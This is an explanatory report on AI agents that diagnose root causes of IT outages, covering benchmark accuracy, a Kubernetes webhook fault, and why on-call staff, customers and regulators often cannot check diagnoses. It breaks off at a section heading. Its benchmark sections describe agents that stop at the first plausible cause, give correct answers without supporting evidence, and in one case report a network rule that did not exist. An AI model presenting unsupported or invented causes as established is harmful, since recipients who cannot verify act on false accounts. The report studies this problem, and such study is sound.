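# AI root-cause diagnoses in IT operations and the people who cannot check them

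## What a root-cause diagnosis is and who receives it

A root-cause diagnosis in IT operations is a statement of what made a computer system fail, how, and in which part of the system. It comes from root-cause analysis, which means tracing a failure from what people noticed back to the underlying fault. Engineers have long done this by hand, but programs built on language models now do some of it. They read a failing system's records, run queries and return a short written answer within minutes. Some of the people who receive that answer could have worked it out themselves, but many could not and still have to act on it by restarting a service, informing a customer or deciding whose budget pays for the repair.

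### The working vocabulary

An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a running service that someone has to deal with. A checkout page that returns errors is an incident, and so is one that takes nine seconds to load. Engineers learn about incidents mostly from telemetry, the records a system keeps about itself. Metrics are numbers sampled over time, such as memory in use or requests per second. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run. Traces record the path of a single request through the system's components and how long each step took. Observability is the practice of inferring a system's internal state from these records, and the tools for doing so.

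Monitoring software sends an alert when a measurement crosses a threshold. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, defines an alert as a notification meant for a human reader and sent to a ticket queue, an email address or a pager. The reader is usually the on-call engineer, the team member whose turn it is to answer alerts and restore service, day or night. An engineer who cannot solve the problem escalates it to someone with more expertise or authority.

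Carrier Management (2026) reported on a survey of 1,039 operations staff and executives by NeuBird AI, a company that sells diagnostic agents. In the survey, 77% of on-call teams received at least ten alerts a day, and 57% said that fewer than three in ten of their alerts called for action. When an incident hurt the business, 93% of organisations brought in three or more engineers, so people start passing an account of the cause to one another early on.

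An engineer can end an outage by undoing a release, restarting a program or adding capacity, without knowing why the outage happened. The explanation often comes later, in a postmortem, which Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes as a written record of the incident, its impact, the actions people took, the root cause or causes, and the follow-up work. Senior engineers at Google review the draft and ask, among other things, whether the root cause goes deep enough. The team then shares the document widely.

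### Symptom, trigger, mechanism and root cause

A symptom is what someone observes, so it depends on which part of the system that person runs. In Google's example, slow database reads are a symptom to the engineer who runs the database and a cause to the engineer who runs the slow website in front of it. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses an older and stricter chain of terms. A fault, which is a bug, broken part or wrong setting, produces errors, meaning abnormal behaviour inside the system. Errors that reach users are failures. Diagnosis works backwards from failure to fault, and it can stop too early at any step.

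The trigger is the event that made the failure happen when it did. The mechanism is the series of steps from fault to symptom. Google defines a root cause as a defect, in software or in the way people work, whose repair gives confidence that the same failure will not happen again in the same way. Contributing factors are conditions that helped cause the failure or made it worse.

People often confuse triggers with root causes, and Google's postmortem template records them separately. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers thousands of outages from 2010 to 2017. New program versions triggered 37% of them and configuration changes another 31%. The leading root-cause categories were faulty software, at 41%, and failures of the development process, at 20%. A diagnosis that blames the two o'clock release may therefore be true but omit what needs to be repaired.

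Some engineers object to the phrase "root cause" altogether. They argue that large services have defences against single faults, so an outage usually requires several things to go wrong together. If any one of these had been absent, the outage would have been smaller or would not have happened. On this view, nothing about the system itself determines which one is *the* cause, so whoever picks one is deciding where to look or whom to blame.

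Google's definition of a root cause allows several for one incident. Its example is an incident caused by too little automation, software that crashed on bad input, and a poorly tested script. Each could stand alone as a root cause, and each needs repair. O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem* describes a 66-minute outage of a Shakespeare search service. It attributes the outage to a combination of exceptional load and a resource leak that occurred whenever a search term was missing from the index. In normal traffic, the leak was too rare for anyone to notice.

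Clark and colleagues built a harder case. They set a program to give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times, loaded it with 3,000 requests a second, and then briefly starved it of processor time. Every request timed out and retried at once, and the retries kept causing more timeouts after the shortage had ended. Engineers call this a metastable failure. None of the agents they tested identified both interacting parts in any problem of this type in their collection.

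Google treats any defect whose repair would stop an incident from recurring as a root cause, so one incident may have several. This makes the phrase "the root cause" misleading, but diagnosis is still useful because whoever repairs the system needs to know what to fix, and a list of everything that contributed doesn't tell them. If a diagnosis names only one of two root causes and the recipient treats it as complete, the incident will happen again. Misattribution means naming a symptom, a coincidence or only part of the cause as the whole cause.

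### A service that kept running out of memory

Su, Pial and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*, describe a fault that separates these terms well. It comes from SREGym, a test environment in which researchers break a live system on purpose and see whether an automated tool can find out what they did. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the profession of keeping services running.)

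The system runs on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across a group of machines. An engineer writes a template that describes a program and sets its memory limit, and Kubernetes runs copies of the program, called pods, from this template. If a pod exceeds its memory limit, the operating system kills it, and Kubernetes records the reason as "OOMKilled" (for "out of memory") and restarts it. Before a new pod starts, Kubernetes can send its description to an admission webhook, a program that approves or rejects new workloads. A *mutating* webhook can also edit them. Companies use these webhooks to apply rules, such as security settings, to every team.

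In the test, a service called nginx-thrift kept running out of memory. Its template allowed 256Mi (mebibytes, each about a million bytes), but its new pods had only 16Mi because a mutating webhook was rewriting the limit as Kubernetes created each pod. The cluster held four other webhook configurations, so a correct diagnosis had to identify which webhook was responsible.

The symptom is the repeated killing and restarting. The mechanism is the edit, which limits the program to 16Mi of memory when it needs more. The root cause is the webhook's configuration. In a real company, the trigger might be a routine restart, because this webhook acts only when Kubernetes creates a pod, and older pods would keep working. The delay between the configuration change and the failure would make the link harder to see.

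An out-of-memory kill can have many causes. Dynatrace, a monitoring vendor, describes engineers investigating one in a reporting service. They had to ask whether the memory pressure was real, whether the settings were too tight, whether somebody had changed them, or whether a new version needed more memory. The plausible answers lead to the following results for nginx-thrift.

| Wrong diagnosis | Why it looks right | What follows if someone acts on it |
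|---|---|---|
| The program leaks memory | Leaks end in exactly this kind of kill | Developers search the code for a defect that is not there |
| Traffic has outgrown the service | More load takes more memory | The team adds copies, and each one starts with 16Mi |
| The template's limit is too low | The kill record points to a limit | The team raises 256Mi to 512Mi, and the webhook rewrites the new pods too |
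| The latest release needs more memory | Releases trigger many outages | The team goes back to the old version, whose new pods also get 16Mi |
| One of the other webhooks did it | Webhooks can edit pods | The team switches off an unrelated rule, and the kills continue |

The third row deserves the most attention because it is standard advice. For a similar symptom in one of its products, Google Cloud tells customers to find out why the program is using the memory, and suggests raising the limits as a quick workaround during an outage, which is often sensible. Agents also raise memory limits, even when memory has nothing to do with the problem. In one of the faults that Clark and colleagues set up, a service lacked a setting it needed, and an agent blamed the low memory limit of a different service and raised it. In another, the database had the wrong password, and agents often blamed memory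 again, although their own checks showed that the network connection worked and the database connection failed.

A half-right diagnosis can look false to a careful recipient. Suppose it reads "nginx-thrift has a memory limit of 16Mi", which is true. The recipient opens the template, finds 256Mi, and concludes that the tool made the number up.

The tool that Su and colleagues tested diagnosed this fault correctly in all five attempts. A conventional program collected the state of 27 services and detected the mismatch between pod and template. A model, Jev, which answers only by choosing from options it receives, then picked the most likely service and the best piece of evidence out of 26. The submitted diagnosis named the webhook, gave both numbers and stated what had happened to the pods. However, the program only inferred that the webhook had made the change, because the evidence showed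 that the limits differed and that this webhook's rules covered this pod. The researchers knew the inference was correct because they had planted the fault, but a recipient in a real company would not have that knowledge.

The fault also occurs in production. Slides from a conference talk, hosted by USENIX, describe a cluster of about 23,000 pods in which pods restarted across many teams with no obvious connection. A mutating webhook had changed the pods' security settings.

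### How an agent arrives at its answer

Most current products are agents, which are language models that repeatedly call tools and read the results before they answer. The products differ in detail but follow much the same sequence.

1. An alert arrives and starts the agent. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe a Google system that intercepts the alert before a human sees it. It has about two minutes to gather recent changes, related anomalies and similar past incidents.
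2. The agent queries the system. In the tests by Clark and colleagues, between 60% and 72% of all tool calls were commands that inspect the cluster without changing it. Two commands, one that lists the state of components and one that fetches logs, made up about 87% of those. Two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, used only 2% to 3% of their calls on metrics, traces and similar data.
3. The model writes down a hypothesis, such as "the pods have too little memory".
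4. It runs further queries. Ideally these could prove the hypothesis wrong. In practice, Clark and colleagues found, agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly and to read later evidence as support for it. Their agents ran 19 to 28 read-only commands on average before changing anything.
5. The agent writes its answer. One Google tool gives the on-call engineer a single lead, with suggested checks and links to the data. Atlassian's system produces a ranked list of hypotheses instead, according to InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026).

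Some agents also attempt a repair after the diagnosis. Google's AI Operator fixes minor incidents on its own and asks for human approval on critical operations. It then waits to see whether the alert clears and investigates again if the alert persists. When it cannot find a cause, it escalates to an engineer and hands over its full history.

The models in those SREGym tests date from early 2026, and newer ones do much better on the benchmark's shorter version. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that their own product got a perfect score on that version's 17 faults. They also write that agents in real production systems still stop at the first plausible cause, and they run a second agent alongside the first to challenge its reasoning.

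A recipient usually reads the fifth step and perhaps skims the others. Checks the agent never made are harder to notice. In the case of the missing setting, two of the agents never inspected the component that lacked it in any run, and a reader of the finished diagnosis would have had to notice that this inspection was missing.

These tools were common by late 2026, though nobody has a good count. Sumo Logic's *The Root Cause Agent* (2026) announced one in October, and Honeycomb (2026) followed in November. Rachleff and colleagues say theirs handles thousands of production alerts a day. The survey figures are older and depend heavily on who answered. In February 2026, 74% of executives in the NeuBird survey said their organisation used AI for incidents, against 39% of practitioners. Among organisations that had deployed it, automated root-cause analysis was the leading use. According to LogicMonitor's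 summary of the SRE Report 2026, 18% of organisations had already implemented AI agents and another 38% planned to within a year. The practitioners' figure is probably the better guide to what was running in February, and the autumn launches have presumably raised it since.

### Who receives it, and why they cannot check

The on-call engineer, often a junior one, receives the diagnosis first. In Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 1,300 people in the field, 89% saw value in AI that helps new users understand a system. Newcomers are also the least able to tell a good explanation from a merely fluent one. Small teams without specialists are in a similar position. One customer that AWS quotes adopted the company's agent partly because its investigations had relied heavily on senior engineers being available. The agent helps with this, but the senior engineers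 were also the people who would have caught a mistake. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports a NeuBird executive's remark that platform teams have stayed the same size or shrunk while the infrastructure they run multiplies. NeuBird sells a product meant to address this problem.

Front-line support staff also receive diagnoses. With one click, an AWS customer can send the agent's whole investigation, including the root cause, to a support engineer who did not see the incident happen. Managers mostly read summaries. *AI in SRE*, by Malesevic and Heiser at Google, describes agents that draft handoff documents and postmortems and manage internal and external messages about an incident. In a PagerDuty survey, 42% of organisations required human involvement in sending incident status updates to stakeholders and customers. Regulators receive diagnoses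 too. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, for instance, banks that have completed the root-cause analysis of a major incident send a final report to their supervisor, which then judges the cause without ever having operated the system.

Cloud customers are the best-documented group. *TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines about 1,300 incidents on Microsoft Azure machines that run AI workloads. The customers do not control the hardware or fully know the software beneath their own, and the provider cannot see the settings of their jobs.

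Several of these obstacles combined in one of their cases. A job failed with a message that it could not open a network device. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, named hardware failure as the most likely cause and suggested a standard diagnostic command to confirm it. The real cause was one of the customer's own settings, which wrongly included a network card reserved for control traffic. Azure's engineers knew what that card was for, but the customer had no particular reason to. The suggested command also does not work inside containers on those machines, even when everything is healthy, so a customer who tried it would have got an error and could easily have taken it as proof of broken hardware.

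This customer couldn't check the diagnosis partly for lack of knowledge and partly for lack of tools. The third obstacle is missing access, since a support worker may understand webhooks well but have no permission to look at the cluster. The fourth is time, which can leave even an expert with full access unable to check a diagnosis at three in the morning. In the NeuBird survey, 61% of organisations put the cost of downtime at $50,000 an hour or more, and at that rate delaying a repair by ten minutes to check the diagnosis costs over $8,000.

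Verification requirements are the time, skill and access that a recipient needs to find out whether a diagnosis is right. They depend on both the diagnosis and the recipient. For the webhook fault, an engineer who can read the cluster and knows that a pod may differ from its template needs a minute or two to compare two numbers. Showing that this webhook and no other made the change takes somewhat longer. A manager who receives the same diagnosis by email cannot do either without the engineer's help.

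When checking a diagnosis takes a lot of effort, accepting it is easier. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It differs from a reasoned decision to trust a tool that has proved reliable, although an observer may not be able to tell which is happening. Customers in the Azure study could either accept a diagnosis or open a ticket and wait for the provider's engineers. The median incident in that study took 52.5 hours to mitigate.

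## Estimating how often AI diagnoses are wrong

How much checking a diagnosis deserves depends partly on how often the tool is wrong. Accuracy figures published in 2026 range from about 25% to more than 90%. The tools differ, but much of the spread comes from what testers count as a right answer and which incidents they include.

Most of the figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Researchers usually build a diagnosis benchmark by breaking a test system on purpose, so they know the cause for certain, which people who investigate real incidents often do not.

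### What counts as a right answer

A diagnosis usually names a place and a type of fault, and explains how the fault led to the symptoms. Testers can score these parts separately or count a diagnosis as correct only if every part is right. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did both in *Cloud-OpsBench*. They planted 57 types of fault in two demonstration systems, an online shop with 11 services (OnlineBoutique) and a ticket-booking system with 41 (TrainTicket), and tested eleven models on the resulting 754 cases. On the OnlineBoutique cases, OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, named the right component in 86%, the right type of fault in 69%, and both in 68%.

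A vendor could truthfully advertise the 86% from that run. That figure is the relevant one for a support worker who only has to decide which team to call, but whoever has to repair the component needs the 68%.

The opposite error also occurred in the ticket system, where Qwen3.5-Plus, a model from Alibaba, named the right type of fault in 79% of cases but the right component in only 67%. Many of the system's services share databases and gateways, so a database failure may appear in the log of a service that merely uses the database.

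These scores are inflated in one respect, because Wang and colleagues gave each agent a list of the allowed components and fault types, which nobody has during a real outage. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) points out similar help in OpenRCA, an older benchmark, where the question states the number of root causes in all 335 cases.

In SREGym, the test environment that supplied the webhook fault, agents write their diagnoses as free text and a second language model grades them. The grader answers nine yes-or-no questions, three each on the location, the mechanism and the extent of the damage, and a diagnosis needs seven yeses to pass. A diagnosis that gets the location and extent right can therefore pass with a vague account of the mechanism. Clark and colleagues also had a human expert grade 100 diagnoses, and their usual grader's verdicts matched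 the expert's on 95. Two other models' verdicts matched the expert's on 85 and 88, so the results depend somewhat on which model does the grading.

Other tools return a ranked list of suspects. Top-one accuracy counts only the first entry, while top-three accuracy counts a list as right if the true cause is among the first three. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a group of agents investigated 12 industrial incidents in the software of autonomous heavy vehicles. The faulty file was among the group's top three suspects in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same model and tools. The reader still has to work out which of the three is right. Someone who picked at random from the group's lists would choose the faulty file about 28% of the time. Even then, the paper notes, finding the file does not establish that the proposed cause is correct.

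*ITBench-AA* (2026), a benchmark of 59 tasks that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs with IBM, penalizes agents for listing wrong causes. An agent scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, it gets the share of its list that is correct, so an answer with one real cause and one wrong one scores 50%. In May 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47% and GPT-5.5 scored 46%. These averages combine fully correct answers, zeros, and answers that found every cause but also listed wrong ones, so 47% is not the share of diagnoses that were right.

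The same results suggest that a long investigation is a poor sign of quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns. Models that investigated longer tended to add symptoms to their lists of causes.

### Familiar faults and new ones

SREGym contains 90 problems. Clark and colleagues took 34 from older benchmarks and wrote 43 similar ones. The remaining 13 involve failures that the older benchmarks lacked, including broken hardware and metastable failures like the endless retries described earlier. Each agent attempted every problem three times. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses for models from early 2026, with no distractions added.

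| Agent and model | All 90 | From older benchmarks (34) | Similar (43) | New (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 | 74.5 | 81.4 | 38.5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 76.5 | 78.3 | 25.6 |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 | 70.6 | 62.8 | 33.3 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 | 42.2 | 46.5 | 15.4 |

Clark and colleagues repeated the runs with noise, adding two small, temporary disturbances every five minutes, such as the restart of an unrelated pod. Overall scores fell by about ten points for the three stronger pairs and by two for the weakest, leaving a range of 38% to 63%. That range is probably a better guide to production, because real systems always have some noise. Claude Code scored higher with noise on the 13 new problems, at 51.3%, but the difference was five runs out of 39, and scores on so few problems can easily vary that much.

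One of the new problems is a failing disk, which occasionally returns an error when a database tries to read a file. Three agents made nine attempts at it without noise, and none got more than two of the nine questions right. They blamed dropped connections, too much traffic, or an application that handled errors badly. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code proposed looking at the disk in any run.

In the metastable problems, agents usually found the visible fault, such as the retry setting, but almost never found the cap on memory or processor time that was paired with it. The cap produces no error message of its own, so an agent finds it only by reading the configuration. In one case, a setting made every program spend far too much time clearing its memory. The agent never looked at that setting. Instead, it noticed a gap of about 300 milliseconds between two services and reported that a network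 rule, which did not exist, was delaying traffic by 150 milliseconds in each direction.

Cloud-OpsBench shows a similar decline. On average, its eleven models got both the component and the fault type right in 59% of cases in the shop and 49% in the ticket system. The best model in the shop was GLM-5.1, with 78%, and the best in the ticket system was GPT-5, with 68%. Wang and colleagues had sorted the fault categories by difficulty before testing. In the shop, GLM-5.1 solved 91% of the easy cases, 73% of the medium ones and 58% of the hard ones. In the ticket system, GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy cases, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The hard cases in the ticket system are slowdowns in which every pod can look healthy, and the best model on them, Qwen3.5-Plus, solved 29%.

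The two research groups disagree about how to run such a test. Wang and colleagues recorded each broken system once and replayed the recording to every model. They argue that the same planted fault can be mild in one live run and severe in the next, so a difference in scores may have nothing to do with the agents. Clark and colleagues keep their systems live because they think a recording reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs. A recording is fairer for comparing two products, while a live system is closer to what an on-call engineer faces.

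Unlike the other two benchmarks, *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) tests agents on many faults at once. It injected about sixty faults into a live system within an hour, so that roughly six were active at any time. The agents received more and more alerts and had to work out which belonged together. A fault counted as located only if the method identified both the exact service and exactly what was wrong with it. The best method, a rule-based alert grouper that used the model Kimi K2.5, located 49% of the faults. The same grouper located 31% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Code and Codex located between 4% and 14%, depending on the model. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before the benchmark removed them.

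The best overall score was 41.3 out of 100, with equal credit for grouping alerts, locating the fault and repairing it. A rule-based program with no language model came second with 33.5. Tian and colleagues designed the hour to be worse than a normal one and capped spending at $8 per run, so these scores are weak evidence of performance under normal conditions. A plain agent scored 38.9 on runs with only five faults, compared with 25.4 otherwise, although those runs differed in other ways too. Large outages, when many things fail at once, are also when the fewest people have time to check a diagnosis.

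### Scores of current models

The full SREGym results predate the models that companies were deploying in late 2026. Rachleff and colleagues reported a perfect score for Devin Oncall, but on the shorter version, which has 17 faults. With 17 successes out of 17, the true error rate on faults of the same kind could still be as high as about 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and the score is not evidence about other kinds of fault.

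*Blast Radius Bench*, a benchmark from the monitoring software company Edge Delta, has tested newer models on 17 incidents in which one service fails and disrupts others. To pass, a model must identify the service that failed first and enough of the path along which the failure spread. In the results of 24 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon passed 65% of their attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 59%. GPT-6 Astra passed 58% of its attempts on the hard incidents.

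Edge Delta chose 17 misleading incidents, in all of which the service with the loudest alerts was not the cause. That would be very unlikely in a normal month. But Edge Delta also trimmed the records of each incident to a few kilobytes, so the models had far less to search than they would in production.

GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 17 incidents three times. It solved eleven of them every time and failed the other six every time. Someone who doubts a diagnosis and asks the same tool again may therefore get the same wrong answer, so a repeated answer does not confirm the diagnosis.

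In late 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led the live leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. The top score had risen nine points since May. GPT-6 Astra ranked outside the top three and used the fewest turns of any model, about 13 per task.

Much higher scores also circulate, usually from tests of knowledge, but it is easier to know what an admission webhook does than to suspect that one is causing a failure. Rootly, which sells incident-management software, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.4% on SRE-skills-bench, a set of questions and answers about operations work. The same model, running in Claude Code, correctly diagnosed 72.6% of the SREGym problems without noise and 62.6% with it.

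A model's score also doesn't carry over to every product that uses the model. The surrounding program, often called the harness, determines which tools the model can call and which records it sees. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared different harnesses with the same models. Averaged over three mid-tier models, simple harnesses ranked the right cause first in 65% to 77% of cases. Published research agents built specifically for root-cause analysis did so in 16% to 53%, and a random ranking did so in 5.5%. Buyers therefore have reason to ask for the score of the whole product.

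### Answers that only sound right

Marking diagnoses by hand is slow, so many studies use a program to measure how closely the wording of each diagnosis matches a reference answer. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be badly misleading. It uses 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, with sentences that gave away the cause removed. Eight models had to name the root cause from the title and a short summary.

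One of their measures, BERTScore, turns each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context and compares the two texts word by word. The models' first answers averaged between 77 and 82 out of 100 for every model and company. Tran and colleagues also read 375 answers from three of the models, including GPT-4.1, and judged 26.4% of them correct. Only seven of the 375 matched the reference precisely, and most of the other correct answers left out details.

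In one incident, Google customers could not attach files to support cases. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers. The model answered that file upload had failed, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". This answer scored highly, which Tran and colleagues attribute to the way people write about incidents. People tend to describe root causes as "A due to B", where A is what users noticed and B is the cause. A is already in the summary, so a model can copy it and get most of the credit even if B is wrong.

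Human readers can be fooled in the same way. A customer who has just seen file uploads fail will recognise the first half of that diagnosis as true, and the second half is too vague to contradict anything.

Scores were much lower on measures that count shared words and phrases. On BLEU, a common one, no model averaged more than about 3 out of 100 for its first answer. A low score is equally uninformative, because a correct diagnosis in different words would also score low. The 26.4% comes from models that had only a summary to work from and no access to the failing system, so an agent with tools should do better.

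### Right answers without the evidence

A model can also name the right cause without having found the evidence for it. To measure this, Wang and colleagues listed the facts an investigator must establish in each case and the observations that would establish them. If an agent's queries turned up a complete set of these observations, the case had *evidence closure*. Agents could take different routes, and extra queries did not count against them.

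In one case, no pods were receiving requests sent to a currency service. Kubernetes sends traffic to pods with certain labels, and someone had configured it to look for two labels when the pods had only one. Confirming the diagnosis required three facts: that no pods were receiving traffic, which labels Kubernetes was looking for, and which labels the pods had. An agent that skipped the last check could still give the right answer, but it would not have shown that the labels differed.

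GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis in 68% of cases on each system. Its diagnosis was correct but its evidence incomplete in 33.1% of all shop cases and 29.4% of all ticket-system cases. This means that nearly half of its correct diagnoses in the shop, and more than four in ten in the ticket system, had incomplete evidence.

Wang and colleagues checked 100 such cases from three models by hand. In 5%, the agent had found good evidence that the researchers had not thought of. In 73%, it had stopped at an informative error message without tracing it to the setting or component behind it. In the other 22%, the evidence still fitted more than one cause, and the agent had guessed. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for failures in data systems, calls a correct answer of this kind a "lucky guess".

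A model can also collect complete evidence and still give the wrong diagnosis. Qwen3-14B, a small model, did this in 21.7% of the shop cases, and GPT-5 did it in 3.9%.

Closure matters to more than researchers, even though a correct guess repairs the system as well as a proof does. An error message that usually has one cause will sometimes have another, and an agent that stops at the message will then give a wrong diagnosis as confidently as a right one. The recipient cannot tell whether the diagnosis is right and has only the evidence to go by. Wang and colleagues also ran GLM-5.1 in several harnesses and found that accuracy stayed about the same, but the share of cases with complete evidence varied substantially. Two products can therefore be equally accurate but differ in how often they give recipients complete evidence to check.

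### What companies report, and how engineers compare

Companies that use these tools mostly publish figures on the tools' speed. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's systems for building and testing software fail. Half of its first analyses appear within 14 minutes of the start of an incident, and its quickest reports have identified the root cause in four minutes or less. The engineer who wrote the article, a member of the team, says that Claude "doesn't always get it right the first time" and that human experience still matters. The article gives no error rate, and Anthropic sells the product. Such an agent might do well on familiar problems, because it starts every investigation with a log of past incidents and has a 617-line set of instructions for one class of bug.

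Counting resolved incidents would overstate how often the tool is right, because systems also recover after wrong diagnoses. In SREGym without noise, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired the system in 78.5% of its runs, but it both repaired the system and diagnosed the fault correctly in only 54.8%. Three in ten of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. For Claude Code the share was about two in ten. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy, and sometimes it noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else. Clark and colleagues also found that a loop of restarts could clear the alert without fixing the defect in 8 of 18 repair problems in the original ITBench.

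It is hard to say whether engineers would do better, because the academic benchmarks compare agents with one another and with simpler programs, not with people working on the same cases. Clark and colleagues write that a human engineer could pursue several hypotheses at once where their agents fixed on one, which is plausible, but they did not test it. People make mistakes of this kind too. The Anthropic engineer's agent once recorded that its author had assumed something from a configuration file before looking at the measurements. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* recommends checking the suspected cause in a human's report separately from the description of what happened.

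Simple programs are the only baseline with measured results. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, a statistical method without a language model ranked the right cause first in 39% of cases and beat two of the published agents. Without a figure for engineers, no one can tell from a tool's 30% error rate whether it is worse than the engineers it relieves, but recipients can still tell how often to expect a wrong answer.

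### From a score to a monthly count

In this invented example, a company has 40 incidents a month. Its AI tool correctly diagnoses 85% of the 32 incidents that are of kinds the company has seen before, and 30% of the 8 that are new. The 85% is a little below what good models reached on the easy cases in Cloud-OpsBench, and the 30% is within the range for the new problems in SREGym.

| Kind of incident | Number | Right | Wrong |
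|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 32 | 27.2 | 4.8 |
| Novel | 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| All | 40 | 29.6 | 10.4 |

The tool is right 74% of the time and produces about ten wrong diagnoses a month. Of these, 54% come from the one-fifth of incidents that are novel. In a trial on familiar incidents alone, the tool would have been right 85% of the time.

If the company has time to check only eight diagnoses a month, it would catch about two of the ten errors by choosing at random, and five or six by choosing the novel incidents. This assumes that somebody can recognise a novel incident when it arrives. A new fault that produces an old symptom will look familiar. The webhook incident from SREGym would probably have seemed routine because its symptoms were ordinary out-of-memory kills.

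The error rate also changes with the mix of incidents, even if the tool stays the same. Suppose there are still 40 incidents a month but 16 are now novel, perhaps because the company has repaired its recurring faults and moved to a new platform. Wrong diagnoses rise to about 15 a month and accuracy falls to 63%. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that the vendor had made the product worse.

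To replace the invented rates with real ones, an organisation needs past incidents whose causes it has confirmed. Datadog, another monitoring vendor, tests its own agent this way. It pairs each known root cause with a snapshot of the signals available at the time, and has the agent investigate the snapshot. The snapshot must leave out anything people learned later, or the agent can read the answer from it. Datadog also splits its results by kind of incident, because a change that improves the agent on one kind can make it worse on another.

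Establishing the true cause also takes work. Two annotators for CloudIR-Bench marked which parts of each report gave the summary, the root cause and the repair. They agreed closely on reports from Google and Azure but noticeably less on those from GitHub and Atlassian. An organisation with vague postmortems will have the same difficulty, and some of what it counts as AI errors will be disagreements about the reference answer.

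Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. If the company in the example checks all 40 diagnoses from one month and finds 74% right, the true rate could plausibly lie between 60% and 88%. The company can learn almost nothing about accuracy on novel incidents from the eight that occur in a single month. After six months it would have 48 of them. If it found 30% of those diagnoses right, the true rate could plausibly lie between 17% and 43%, provided that neither the tool nor the kinds of incident had changed over that period.

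## Recognising the ways a diagnosis goes wrong

Anthropic's model, Claude, has repeatedly misread the chart that one kind of outage at the company produces. Alex Palcuie, an engineer on the team that keeps Claude running, uses Claude to investigate Claude's own outages. He described the problem in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* at the QCon London conference in March 2026.

The case depends on how a language model produces text. It generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. To avoid reprocessing that text for every new token, servers process the prompt once, in a step called prefill, and keep the intermediate results in a key-value cache. This cache can take up gigabytes and is easily lost. When servers lose it, they have to process many prompts again, using computing power that nobody had set aside.

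Palcuie's chart of such an outage plots requests and errors. Requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both drop together. Each time Palcuie asked what had happened, Claude said that request volume had increased, diagnosed a capacity problem, and recommended adding servers. Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times. A note in Claude's standing instructions fixes the problem in this case, but Palcuie found that Claude still confuses correlation with causation in others.

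### Two causes that produce the same chart

A causal graph shows what affects what. It consists of things connected by arrows, and an arrow from A to B means that a change in A brings about a change in B. Claude and Palcuie had different graphs in mind:

- Growth in demand: more people use the service → requests rise → servers run out of computing power → errors rise.
- Lost cache: servers lose the cache → they process old prompts again → they run out of computing power → errors rise. The request count goes up as a side effect.

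Palcuie does not explain the side effect, but there are two likely reasons for it, neither of which involves new customers. Programs commonly resend failed requests, so errors may produce more requests, as in the metastable failures described earlier. The line may instead count prefill work. The published transcript labels it "filter requests", which could be a mishearing of "prefill requests". If it is, every reprocessed prompt would add to the count.

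Under both explanations, requests and errors rise and fall together, so the chart fits either one. Timing doesn't help, because the two lines move at the same moment. The explanations differ on the state of the cache and the number of people using the service, and the chart shows neither. Adding servers might end the outage in both cases, since the new machines could do the repeated work. If the cache was at fault, the team would then take the recovery as confirmation of the wrong diagnosis, pay for servers it did not need and leave the cache broken.

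The cache hit rate, the share of lookups in which servers find saved work in the cache, distinguishes the two graphs. It drops sharply as the trouble starts if the cache was lost, but should stay near its usual level, at least at first, if demand grew. A real surge can push older entries out of a full cache, so a gradual fall later would fit either cause. In that case the number of distinct customers or conversations is a better guide, because retries and reprocessed prompts do not inflate it. These checks follow from the graphs, though Palcuie's talk does not spell them out. A recipient without access to the data can still ask whether more people were using the service that evening.

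A recipient who does not ask questions is easy to convince. *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyses how one person can persuade another with a causal story that fits the data. It defines a naïve receiver as someone who cannot tell correlation from causation. To persuade such a person that x causes y, the persuader only has to show that the two are correlated and claim that one affects the other. The paper's example is a union that shows workers data in which union members earn more. A naïve receiver rejects a causal claim only when the two things are not correlated at all. A chart attached to a diagnosis therefore gives this reader very little protection. Palcuie warns that new team members accept the capacity explanation immediately.

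### Blaming the most conspicuous effect

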